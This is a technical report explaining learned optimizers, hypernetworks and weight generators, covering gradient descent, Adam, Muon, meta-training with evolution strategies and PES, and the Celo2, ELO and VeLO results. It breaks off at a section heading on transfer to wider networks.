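# Learned optimizers, hypernetworks and weight generators: models that train other models

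## How networks are trained, and which parts a learned model can take over

Learned optimizers, hypernetworks and weight generators are machine-learning systems that produce or change neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training finds weights that make the network useful for some job, such as predicting the next word of a text. The standard method is gradient descent, which makes a long series of small corrections using a rule that people wrote. The systems described here take over some or all of that work. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) dates the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take in their own weights and predict updates for them.

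In this report, the target model is the network being trained, adapted or generated. A learned trainer is any learned system that supplies the target model's updates, weights or training signal. A hand-designed optimizer is an update rule that people wrote.

### One training step

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a single number for how badly the network does on its examples, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *OmniOpt*, a survey of more than a hundred optimizers, write it as an average:

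L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the output the network should produce for it, and ℓ is the error on that one example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is how fast the loss changes when that weight increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

Take a network with a single weight w and the loss L(w) = (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. Its gradient is 2(w − 3). At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6, so raising w lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves w against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate, η. With η = 0.1 the step is

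w_new = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step starts from a gradient of −4.8 and takes w to 1.08, where the loss is about 3.69. The steps shrink as the slope flattens out. A bad learning rate spoils all this. With η = 1 the weight jumps from 0 to 6, where the loss is 9 again, and then back to 0, for ever; with anything larger it flies off.

A large language model has billions of weights, so its gradient is a list of billions of slopes. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first. Processing the entire training corpus at every step would take far too much computation, so each step uses a small random batch of examples, which gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because of this noise.

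### From gradient to update

Plain SGD multiplies the batch gradient by one learning rate, shared by all the weights, and subtracts the result from them. SGD with momentum keeps the shared learning rate but replaces the latest gradient with m, a running average of recent gradients. In m, slopes that keep the same sign from batch to batch add up, and slopes that flip back and forth largely cancel.

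Adam, which AdamW builds on, scales each weight's step separately. It stores two running averages per weight, m for the gradient and v for the squared gradient, and moves the weight by η · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and a correction factor makes up for that. A weight whose gradients are typically in the thousandths therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are in the hundreds. On the first step, the ratio is the gradient divided by its own size, which is 1 or −1, so in the example above Adam with η = 0.1 would take w from 0 to 0.1, however steep the loss.

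The W in AdamW stands for weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero to discourage the network from fitting noise in its training data. Earlier optimizers did this by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that Adam then divides the penalty's gradient by √v, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and subtracts η·λ·θ directly from each weight, where λ sets the strength of the decay, so all weights shrink at the same rate.

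Muon, from 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon keeps the directions of the momentum matrix and sets all the strengths to roughly one. If the matrix's singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, the update is close to UVᵀ. Computing the decomposition at each step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication known as Newton–Schulz iteration. *NorMuon* (2025) gives five rounds as typical. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose is to learn in rare directions as well as in the few dominant ones.

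If the momentum matrix is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1, SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second, while Muon moves both about equally. Adam would also move them about equally in this case, but it differs from Muon when a strong direction is a mixture of many weights, because Adam rescales each weight separately and Muon rescales whole directions. Muon also covers only part of a network. In *Muon optimizer*, the code repository for the method, Jordan tells users to use AdamW for embeddings, output heads and all parameters that are single numbers or vectors.

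Any learned replacement has to compete with Muon and AdamW. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring language models whose developers disclose the optimizer all use one of these two or a variant of Muon.

These optimizers look different, but they all fit the description in *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022). An optimizer is a function that takes the current weights, the gradient and some stored state (for Adam, the two averages) and returns new weights and new state. The state can be large; Li and colleagues put Adam's at 8 bytes per weight, or about 56 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Under this description, the function could be a neural network instead of a short formula with three or four settings.

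### The inner loop and the outer loop

If the update rule has weights of its own, something has to train those too. Researchers describe the arrangement as two nested loops. The inner loop trains the target model in the way just described. The outer loop trains the learned trainer: it looks at how well the inner loop turned out and adjusts the trainer so that the next inner loop turns out better. With ω for the weights of the learned trainer, Hospedales and colleagues write the pair as

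outer: choose ω to minimize the sum, over tasks, of L_meta(θ*(ω))

inner: θ*(ω) = the weights θ that minimize L_task(θ, ω)

L_meta is the meta-objective, often the target model's loss on examples held back from the inner loop. A task is a dataset together with a loss, and running the outer loop over many tasks is called meta-training. The outer loop sets ω, and the inner loop cannot change it. The outer loop can use gradients (meta-gradients, which pass back through the steps of the inner loop), evolutionary search or reinforcement learning.

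Ordinary training also has an outer loop. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes such training as the special case in which people tune the outer parameters by hand.

Meta-generalization is how well a learned trainer works on tasks, model sizes and run lengths absent from its meta-training. The one-weight example shows how it can fail, even when the trainer has only one parameter. Suppose the tasks are losses of the form a(w − 3)², where a sets the steepness, and the outer loop adjusts only η. Each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 2ηa. If the only training task has a = 1, the best choice is η = 0.5, which reaches the minimum in one step. On a task with a = 4, the same η multiplies the distance by −3, so w overshoots and ends up three times as far away. If the outer loop trains on both tasks and minimizes the larger of the two remaining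 distances, it arrives at η = 0.2, which leaves 60% of the distance in each. But on a new task with a = 6, only 1.5 times as steep as the steepest training task, that η multiplies the distance by −1.4, so every step moves w farther from the minimum.

### Adapters and distillation

Two techniques from everyday practice come up again and again in work on learned trainers.

The first is the LoRA adapter. Retraining all the weights of a large model for each new use takes a lot of computation, and storing each full copy takes a lot of space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing each chosen weight matrix W and adding a trainable change BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A, is the adapter's rank r. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, W holds about 151 million numbers, while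 B and A at rank 4 hold 98,304 in total. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Gradient descent then trains only B and A, and afterwards the user can add BA into W, so the adapter adds no computation at run time. LoRA is not itself a learned trainer, but it matters here because another network can generate a small adapter far more easily than a whole language model.

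Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006, who fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. The usual modern form comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. An ordinary label for a photograph is just "cat". A teacher's output might be 94.7% cat, 4.7% lynx and 0.6% truck, and the student learns from it that cats look more like lynxes than like trucks. The method divides the teacher's raw scores by a temperature before turning them into probabilities, which makes the small percentages larger. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 give the percentages above; at temperature 4 they give about 57, 27 and 16. The method softens the student's outputs in the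 same way, and the student's loss measures how much they differ from the teacher's.

### Four kinds of output

Hospedales and colleagues list about a dozen things that an outer loop can learn, from starting weights to training data. Systems that train other models are more usefully grouped by what the trainer outputs, because that largely determines whether the target model's gradients still need to be computed.

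| Output | Learned trainer | Target model's gradients when it is in use | Gradients behind the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update | Learned optimizer | Needed at every step | Meta-training runs many inner loops, each with its own gradients |
| A set of weights | Hypernetwork | Not needed | Its training sends gradients through the target model |
| A sample from a distribution of weights | Weight generator | Not needed | Gradient descent trained the networks it learns from |
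| A training target or a score | Teacher, learned loss, reward model | Needed at every step, by an ordinary optimizer | Depends on the trainer; usually ordinary training |

A learned optimizer changes standard training the least of the four. Backpropagation usually still computes the gradient, and a small network replaces the formula that turns it into an update. Hospedales and colleagues mention exceptions that use only loss values.

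A hypernetwork skips the inner loop when generating weights for a target model. It takes a description of the target model's task (a task label, a text, a handful of examples) and outputs the weights in one forward pass. Hospedales and colleagues give a toy version, a function that maps a training set directly to the coefficients of a linear regression. In the standard training set-up, described by Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, the hypernetwork generates weights, the target model runs on the task with them, and the error flows back through the target model into the hypernetwork. Only the hypernetwork's own weights are updated, and it is given no examples of good target weights.

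A weight generator learns from a model zoo, a collection of trained networks, and treats each network's weights as an image generator treats a photograph. In the diffusion version described by Han and colleagues, training adds noise to real weights step by step and teaches a network to remove it. Generation then starts from pure noise and produces a new set of weights, which differs with each draw. This training doesn't strictly need an outer loop, since the generator can learn to match the zoo without anyone scoring the networks it produces.

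A trainer that supplies a target or a score changes the training objective but leaves the optimizer unchanged. Examples include distillation teachers, reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and learned losses, which are small networks that take in the target model's predictions and return a number for the optimizer to reduce. A standard optimizer such as AdamW or Muon still updates the weights. This is the most conventional kind of learned trainer, and the teacher is often an ordinary model that wasn't meta-trained to teach.

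Some methods combine these approaches. For example, an outer loop can learn starting weights from which a few gradient steps solve a new task. This method produces weights, but it still needs gradients to adapt them to the task.

### What does not count

Of the related techniques, tuning a learning rate is the hardest to distinguish from training a learned optimizer. Metz and colleagues grant that there is "no formal difference" between choosing hyperparameters (settings such as η) and training a learned optimizer, and the one-weight example above was both. In practice, they differ in how many values must be learned. A person or a random search can tune a few settings, but even the deliberately tiny network that Metz and colleagues propose as an update rule has 197 weights, which require methods that improve all of them together in small steps. Hyperparameter controllers are an intermediate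 case, in which a small network adjusts Adam's settings during training but Adam's formula still computes the update.

Architecture search also uses an outer loop, sometimes a gradient-based one, to choose which layers a network has and how they connect. An ordinary optimizer can still supply the network's weights.

A language model can learn a pattern from examples in its context window, the text it can process at once, without changing its weights. What it learns is held in its activations, the temporary values it computes while it runs. The same is true of a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an internal search for some objective, as long as the search doesn't change any network's weights. Suppose a user gives five worked examples to a language model in a prompt, and the same five to a hypernetwork that generates a LoRA adapter. Both methods may produce the same answer to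 a sixth question, but only the adapter retains what was learned after the user deletes the examples.

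## What a learned optimizer is and how it is trained

A learned optimizer is a function f with adjustable weights φ, which take the place of ω in the two-loop formula above. At every step of the inner loop, f takes in the current gradient and some record of earlier ones, and outputs a change to the target model's weights θ:

θ_new = θ − f(gradient features; φ)

SGD also has this form. Its f multiplies the gradient by η, which is the only entry in φ. In a learned optimizer, f contains a neural network, and φ has from about two hundred to tens of thousands of entries.

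### The recurrent design

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues built f from an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next. The hidden state can summarize past gradients, as momentum does, but meta-training determines what the summary contains.

A network that took in all of the target model's gradients at once would need far too many weights of its own. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead ran a small LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, separately for each weight of the target model. The copies share the same φ but have separate hidden states, so the same φ can train a target model of any size. The drawback is that this optimizer needs much more memory than Adam. Each LSTM layer stores 40 numbers, so the optimizer stores 80 for every weight it trains, while Adam stores two.

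They trained φ with Adam, backpropagating the target model's loss through the updates that led to it, in segments of 20 steps within runs of 100. They minimized the sum of the losses along the run to get a training signal from every step, not just the last. A change in φ changes the target model's weights and therefore its next gradient. They ignored this effect when backpropagating, which avoided computing second derivatives of the loss.

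The LSTM beat Adam and other standard optimizers on small problems like those in its meta-training. After meta-training on a network with one layer of 20 units, it still worked on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers. It failed when the units used ReLU, another common activation function, instead of the sigmoid. Training a small convolutional network required two LSTMs, one for the convolutional layers and one for the rest.

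### One small network, run on every weight

*Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2019) replaced the LSTM with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with no hidden state. The optimizer instead kept its memory in running averages with hand-designed formulas. Most later designs build on a version that Metz and colleagues published in 2022. One step of that version works as follows.

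The optimizer first updates its running averages. For each weight, it stores one average of the squared gradient and three averages of the gradient, taken over short, medium and long periods (roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps in later versions). For each weight matrix, it also stores the average squared gradient of every row and every column, a method from the memory-saving optimizer Adafactor. These extra averages take up almost no memory, since a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights but needs only 2,000 of them.

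The optimizer uses the averages to compute 39 input features per weight. They include the gradient, the weight's current value, the averages themselves, and ratios such as the one Adam uses as its step. Eleven of the features depend only on the step number t. They have the form tanh(t/x), with x ranging from 1 to 100,000, so they track training progress over different timescales. The optimizer then divides each of the other 28 features by its root mean square (RMS) over the whole matrix, so the MLP's inputs hardly change if all the gradients in a layer become a thousand times larger.

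The MLP has two hidden layers of four units each. It outputs two numbers for each weight, a direction d and a magnitude m (not to be confused with Adam's running average m), and the update is

θ_new = θ − λ₁ · d · exp(λ₂ · m)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are both fixed at 0.001 to keep early steps small. If d = −2 and m = 0, the weight rises by 0.002. Since d can be positive or negative and of any size, it sets the direction of the step and much of its length. The exponential is always positive, so m can only stretch or shrink the step, and it has to reach about 693 to double it. A network that merely copied Adam's ratio from its inputs to d would behave much like Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, so meta-training has a good hand-designed rule within easy reach.

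Meta-training sets the MLP's 190 weights and the seven decay rates of the running averages, for a total of 197 parameters. The optimizer uses the same 197 parameters to update every weight of the target model. One weight's update can depend on another's gradient only through statistics of the whole matrix, such as the row and column averages.

Some recent designs are larger. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a learned optimizer with 37,389 parameters that holds past gradients in a series of slots. Six slots covered 63 steps during meta-training, which is consistent with each slot being twice as long as the one before (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). At that rate, 15 slots would cover more than 30,000 steps, so the optimizer can keep a record of an entire long training run.

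### The meta-objective

Meta-training looks for the φ that gives the lowest loss over many training runs:

minimize over φ: E_task [ (1/T) Σₜ L(θₜ) ]

The sum runs from t = 1 to T, the length of the unroll, and the learned update produces each θₜ from θₜ₋₁. E_task is the average over randomly drawn tasks and starting weights.

Averaging the loss over the whole run rewards an optimizer for lowering it early. The alternative is to count only the final loss, as in the meta-training of VeLO, a much larger learned optimizer from 2022. A single run with a very high loss can also dominate the average, so Metz and colleagues capped the loss in their ten-class classification tasks at ln 10, about 2.3, which is the loss of a network that gives every class the same probability.

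### Why backpropagation through a long run fails

The obvious way to minimize the meta-objective is to backpropagate through the entire run, and a single weight is enough to show what goes wrong. Let the loss be ½aθ², and let the optimizer be gradient descent with one learnable setting, η. The gradient is aθ, so each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. After N steps from θ₀ the loss is

L_N = ½a(1 − ηa)^(2N) θ₀²

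and its derivative with respect to η is

dL_N/dη = −N a² (1 − ηa)^(2N−1) θ₀²

With a = 1, θ₀ = 1 and N = 100, the derivative is −100(1 − η)^199. At η = 0.5 its size is about 10^−58, and at η = 2.1 it is about 10^10.

The tiny slope at η = 0.5 does no harm here, because the loss is already almost zero. But real losses are steep in some directions and flat in others. Suppose there is a second, flatter weight with a = 0.001, also starting at 1, and the meta-objective is the sum of the two final losses. The flatter weight benefits from a larger η, and the sum is lowest near η = 1.93, but at η = 0.5 its slope is only about −0.00009. At η = 2.1, the slope is again about 10^10. A meta-learning rate small enough to keep updates stable there would make no visible progress anywhere else. Using the average loss over the run instead of the final loss only reduces the slope at η = 2.1 to about 10^9.

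Metz and colleagues derived the general version in 2019. For a network with many weights, the derivative contains a product of matrices I − ηH, one for each step of the run, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If these matrices tend to stretch some direction, the product grows exponentially with the length of the run.

The surface can also become jagged. In one of their toy problems, gradient descent with momentum starts on a curve with two valleys. With low momentum it settles in the nearer valley, and with somewhat more it reaches the deeper one. Over a long run, the final loss as a function of momentum has near-vertical jumps between these outcomes, and the slope at a jump is not a useful guide to how to change the momentum. They found similar behavior in a small neural network, which they trained for 40 steps with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484,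 using the same random numbers each time. The runs started out together but ended in very different places.

Backpropagation through a full run also takes a lot of memory or compute, because it has to store or recompute the intermediate results of every step. Each run yields only one update of φ.

A common remedy is truncation, which cuts the run into segments and backpropagates only within each one. This prevents the explosion but biases the gradient, which ignores each segment's effect on later ones. Metz and colleagues used truncation to learn Adam's learning rate for a small image classifier, starting close to the best value. With short segments, the learning rate moved away from that value and the loss rose. The sum of the segment gradients tended to point in the opposite direction from the true gradient.

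### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the meta-gradient without backpropagating through the run. The method adds random noise ε to φ, trains a target model with the altered optimizer, and checks whether the loss got better or worse. In practice the noise comes in pairs, ε and −ε. With n pairs, and σ for the standard deviation of the noise, the estimate is

g = (1 / 2nσ²) Σᵢ εᵢ [L(φ + εᵢ) − L(φ − εᵢ)]

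The estimator can be checked on L(φ) = φ² at φ = 1, where the true slope is 2. With σ = 0.1, a draw of ε = 0.1 gives losses of 1.21 and 0.81 and an estimate of 2. Draws of 0.2 and 0.02 give estimates of 8 and 0.08, but the average over many draws is 2.

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient of a smoothed version of the meta-objective L, averaged over points near the optimizer's parameters φ. Smoothing turns cliffs and jumps in L into slopes that small steps can follow. ES also needs no derivatives of L, so it can target quantities such as accuracy that have no useful gradient. The estimates are noisy, and the noise generally grows with the number of parameters in φ, which favours small optimizers.

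Which estimator is less noisy can change during meta-training. Metz and colleagues computed both the ES estimate and a backpropagation estimate of the gradient of the same blurred objective. Early in meta-training, the variance of the backpropagation estimate was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES. Later it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher. They averaged the two, giving more weight to whichever had lower variance at the time.

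ES still needs complete training runs for each update to φ. Cutting the runs into segments brings back the truncation bias, because the method resets all the altered target models to a common state after each segment and so loses the effect of the noise on later segments.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, removed this bias with two changes. Each noisy copy of the optimizer keeps its own target model from one segment to the next, and the method multiplies a segment's loss by the sum of all the noise that the copy has received so far. For segment k, the estimate is

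g_k = (1 / 2nσ²) Σᵢ ξₖ,ᵢ [L_k⁺ − L_k⁻], with ξₖ,ᵢ = ε₁,ᵢ + … + εₖ,ᵢ

L_k⁺ and L_k⁻ are the segment's losses for the two members of pair i. The method, called PES, updates φ after each segment and then continues the same runs.

A run with two segments shows why this works. Suppose that increasing φ by one unit during the first segment raises that segment's loss by 2 but leaves the target model in a better state, which lowers the second segment's loss by 5. Increasing φ by one unit during the second segment raises that segment's loss by 1. The true gradient is 2 − 5 + 1 = −2, so φ should increase. Truncated ES restarts from a common state before the second segment, so it omits the −5, estimates the gradient as 2 + 1 = 3, and moves φ the wrong way.

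In PES, the target model is still affected by ε₁ when it enters the second segment. Multiplying the second loss by ε₁ + ε₂ therefore gives an estimate that includes both the −5 and the 1. The first loss only needs to be multiplied by ε₁, because ε₂ comes later and is independent of that loss, so the product of the two averages to zero. The two estimates add up to 2 − 4 = −2, which is correct.

PES is unbiased for the blurred objective, but for the original objective only if that is quadratic. The proof also assumes that φ stays constant during a run. In practice φ changes after every segment, so the target model's state depends partly on older versions of the optimizer. Small meta-learning rates limit the resulting error. Because ξ keeps growing, it also adds noise to the estimate. When Vicol and colleagues split a text of 10,000 characters into more and more segments, the variance of the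 estimate fell at first and then rose steadily.

In practice, PES still reached lower losses than truncated ES, and gave more consistent results across starting values of φ, when used to meta-train an MLP optimizer on 1,000-step runs cut into four-step segments. Li, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies*, analysed a family of such estimators and found that the one with the lowest variance keeps the same noise for the entire run instead of drawing new noise for each segment. But PES is still the usual choice, and both 2026 systems described below use it.

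### Keeping the inner loop stable

Better gradient estimates don't stop a learned optimizer from making the target model diverge. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied when this happens on a noisy quadratic, a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point moves randomly from step to step. They gave the optimizer a hand-designed part, which is plain gradient descent with step size b, and a learned part p:

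θ_new = θ − (b + p) × gradient

In their analysis p is a matrix, but the one-weight case contains the main idea. On a loss with steepness a, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − (b + p)a. The distance doesn't grow as long as this factor lies between −1 and 1, which gives

−b ≤ p ≤ 2/a − b

With a = 1, a badly trained p of −0.2 moves uphill and multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1.2 at every step. Adding b = 0.5 changes the factor to 0.7, so the run converges. But the same addition can also make a stable run diverge. With p = 1.8, the factor is −0.8 without b and −1.3 with it.

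The analysis also connects the stability of the inner loop to that of meta-training, since the meta-gradient generally explodes when the target model diverges. After t steps, the expected loss contains the factor to the power 2t, and the meta-gradient contains it to the power 2t − 1, which is where the exponent of 199 in the earlier example came from.

Harrison and colleagues used these results to design an optimizer called STAR, which adds a few parameters to the 197-parameter design. Its hand-designed part is a term similar to Adam, and the network learns how strongly to apply it. Strong weight decay on φ keeps the learned part small. STAR also divides the learned part by a running estimate of the gradient's size, as Adam does. In the quadratic model, an ideal version of this division raises the upper limit from 2/a to 2/√a, or from 0.02 to 0.2 when a = 100.

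Harrison and colleagues meta-trained both optimizers on runs of 2,000 steps. The original design diverged on longer runs, while STAR stayed stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. The theory is only a rough guide, since a neural network's curvature changes as it trains. According to Harrison and colleagues, ordinary training also tends to run very close to the upper limit, which makes large steps risky.

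### Celo2, line by line

In STAR the network still influences how far each weight moves. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, took that decision away from the network altogether. One step of their optimizer runs as follows:

1. Update the running averages. They are nearly the same as in the 197-parameter design: three of the gradient, one of its square, and the row and column averages.
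2. For each weight matrix, compute the input features and normalize them. There are no clock features, because the user now sets the schedule.
3. Run the MLP, which has two hidden layers of eight units, on every weight. It outputs only a direction d, and the values of d together form a matrix D.
4. Apply five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration to D, as Muon does to its momentum matrix.
5. Divide D by its RMS, so that its entries have a typical size of 1.
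6. Set θ_new = θ − η·D − η·λ·θ, where the last term is AdamW's weight decay.

In step 4, each round replaces every singular value s of the matrix with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 becomes about 0.71 and one of 0.01 becomes about 0.70, so the tenfold difference between them almost disappears.

Moudgil and colleagues' meta-training took only 4.5 GPU-hours. They used four image classification tasks with pictures shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and minimized the average loss using PES with segments of 50 steps. To add variety to the four tasks, they multiplied the target model's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000 at the start of each run. This helped more than any other ingredient they tested. Without it, the loss on a small language model was 4.417 instead of 3.812.

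People designed most of what happens in a Celo2 step:

| Part of Celo2 | Learned or hand-built |
|---|---|
| Combining the features into a direction | Learned (the MLP) |
| Choice of features and decay rates | Hand-built |
| Equalizing the singular values | Hand-built, from Muon |
| Size of the update | Hand-built: division by the RMS, then a learning rate that the user tunes |
| Learning-rate schedule | Hand-built: a short warm-up, then a gradual decline |
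| Weight decay | Hand-built, from AdamW |
| Updates for embeddings and for parameters that are not matrices | Hand-built (AdamW) |

The learned η in the previous section failed on a steeper task because it was the wrong size. Celo2 guards against this by not letting the network set the size of the update. Multiplying D by ten would change nothing, since step 5 divides the factor out again. Celo2's predecessor, Celo, learned its own schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for Celo's failure on large models. When they restored the magnitude output m, the loss on the small language model rose from 3.812 to 3.900.

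But this leaves the learned part with little influence, because once Newton–Schulz has evened out the singular values, only the directions of D still matter. In one comparison by Moudgil and colleagues, Celo2 and Muon differed only in the matrix given to step 4, which was the MLP's output in Celo2 and ordinary momentum in Muon. Their final losses on a model the size of GPT-2 differed by less than 0.001. Celo2-base, a simpler version that uses the MLP for all parameters and omits step 4, also trained that model stably, but not as well.

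### ELO: longer runs and an expert to imitate

Training a language model takes tens of thousands of steps, far more than the 2,000 in Celo2's longest meta-training runs. Most runs are much shorter, because the usual method draws their lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale. With limits of 100 and 2,000 steps, half the runs end before step 450 and fewer than a quarter go past step 1,000. Each run also starts from fresh random weights. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach wastes computation on the early steps, which a learned optimizer soon handles well, and neglects the later ones, where it tends to fail.

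ELO changes the meta-training and can be applied to different optimizers, including Celo2. After each run, it saves the state of the target model and optimizer at the step with the lowest loss, just before the run stalled or diverged. The next run starts from this saved state with a probability of 80%, and otherwise from scratch, so five runs in a row form one long run on average. Training reached step 91,221 with a probability of 90%, even though no single run was longer than 2,000 steps.

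This resume buffer has a drawback: early in meta-training, it exposes a poor optimizer to the hardest part of the job. Used alone, it produced large, noisy meta-gradients and a worse optimizer. ELO therefore adds an expert, a hand-designed optimizer that guides the learned one at first. Let r be the share of meta-training completed so far, from 0 to 1. At every inner step both optimizers propose new weights, and the target model moves to a blend of the two:

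θ_new = (1 − r) · θ_expert + r · θ_learned

At the start, the expert alone determines the path, so the target model's loss reveals nothing about the learned optimizer. The training signal has to come from imitation instead, and the meta-loss shifts from imitation to the task at the same rate:

L_meta = (1 − r) · L_imitation + r · L_task

The imitation loss combines a direction term, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the learned optimizer's update and the expert's, with a length term, which is the difference between the updates' lengths. Huang and colleagues got the best results with a weight of 0.7 on direction and 0.3 on length. By the end of training only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can improve on its expert. Adam was the best expert for a plain MLP optimizer, while Muon was best for Celo2, which already contains Muon's Newton–Schulz step.

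Expert guidance alone stabilized meta-training, and adding the buffer improved the results further, especially late in long runs. For Celo2, ELO raised the meta-training time on one GPU from about five hours to under six and a half. Huang and colleagues prove that PES remains unbiased when a run resumes, provided the buffer also saves the accumulated noise ξ. The proof makes the same assumptions as the original one and doesn't cover whether choosing the saved step by its loss introduces bias.

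The 80% setting deserves some caution because they chose it using one of the benchmarks on which they then compare ELO with AdamW and Muon. It gave the lowest loss when training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, but a probability of 10% worked best on their intermediate test, an image task of 10,000 steps.

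## Whether learned optimizers outperform hand-designed ones

The best learned optimizers of 2026 beat well-tuned AdamW in several published comparisons. One of them, Celo2 meta-trained with ELO, also beats Muon on small language models, but Muon did better when Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights.

Meta-training an optimizer on hundreds of full-size language-model runs is too expensive, so all such results depend on meta-generalization along three axes: model size (width, or units per layer, and depth, or number of layers), run length and kind of task. An optimizer may generalize along one axis and fail along another, and pretraining a large language model usually involves changes along all three at once.

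### VeLO and its limits

VeLO ("versatile learned optimizer") was an attempt to achieve meta-generalization through scale. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) meta-trained it for about 4,000 TPU-months, using 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks. Moudgil and colleagues put this at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. A program generated the tasks by randomly combining architectures, datasets and sizes. The tasks included training image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers. Runs lasted up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 in a final phase. VeLO has no learning rate to tune. The user enters only the planned number of steps, and the network sets the schedule.

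Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small tasks, each of which takes less than an hour on one chip. Using the best of 15 learning rates for Adam, they counted how many steps it needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, over four times as many on about half, and over sixteen times as many on 14%. They also tried 1,000 combinations of settings for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on each task. A single run of VeLO beat the best of these on more than 85% of the tasks.

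But VeLO broke down along all three axes:

- **Model size.** On vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, VeLO kept up with a heavily tuned Adam at the smaller sizes, fell behind at 300 million weights and did clearly worse at 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable, and it lost to an untuned hand-designed optimizer that used a quarter of the batch size. Metz and colleagues put the limit at about 500 million weights, and Moudgil and colleagues at 600 million.
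- **Run length.** On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO was far ahead of tuned Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, its results got worse even in absolute terms.
- **Kind of task.** VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning. With one standard algorithm, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam. With another, it only learned to stand still.

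Even below the size limit, VeLO sometimes needed tuning. Many runs training a language model with 100 million weights diverged until Metz and colleagues added weight decay, whose strength the user has to choose.

The 83 tasks also resembled those in VeLO's meta-training. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested it independently on four larger workloads from the industry consortium MLCommons: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing MRI scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, and measured how long each took to reach a target. The target was roughly the best typical result that any optimizer had achieved after 75% of the time limit. These are the times, in seconds, for the training targets:

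| Workload | Adam | VeLO | VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 3,746 | missed | 6,088 |
| FastMRI | 5,817 | missed | missed |
| ImageNet | 48,341 | missed | missed |
| OGBG | 9,277 | 13,215 | missed |

VeLO makes much of its progress just before the planned end of a run, so its results depend on the planned length. With the shorter plan, it reached a target it had missed before, but no longer reached the one it had met. Rezk and colleagues conclude that the planned number of steps needs tuning for each problem. The last column is also the fairer comparison, because Adam's learning-rate schedule ended after about 75% of the available steps too.

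VeLO did much better on validation data, reaching three of the four targets in time, while NAdamW reached two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains this. On several of these workloads, minimizing the training loss makes the model worse on new data, and VeLO was less good at minimizing it. VeLO was also slower per step, by about 39% compared with NAdamW on Criteo but by less than 1% compared with SGD on OGBG, so it took fewer steps within the time limit, which has the same effect as stopping early.

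Four workloads are a small sample, but the hand-designed optimizers were untuned, and VeLO still did worse than Adam on training loss, which it was meta-trained to minimize.

### Transfer to wider networks

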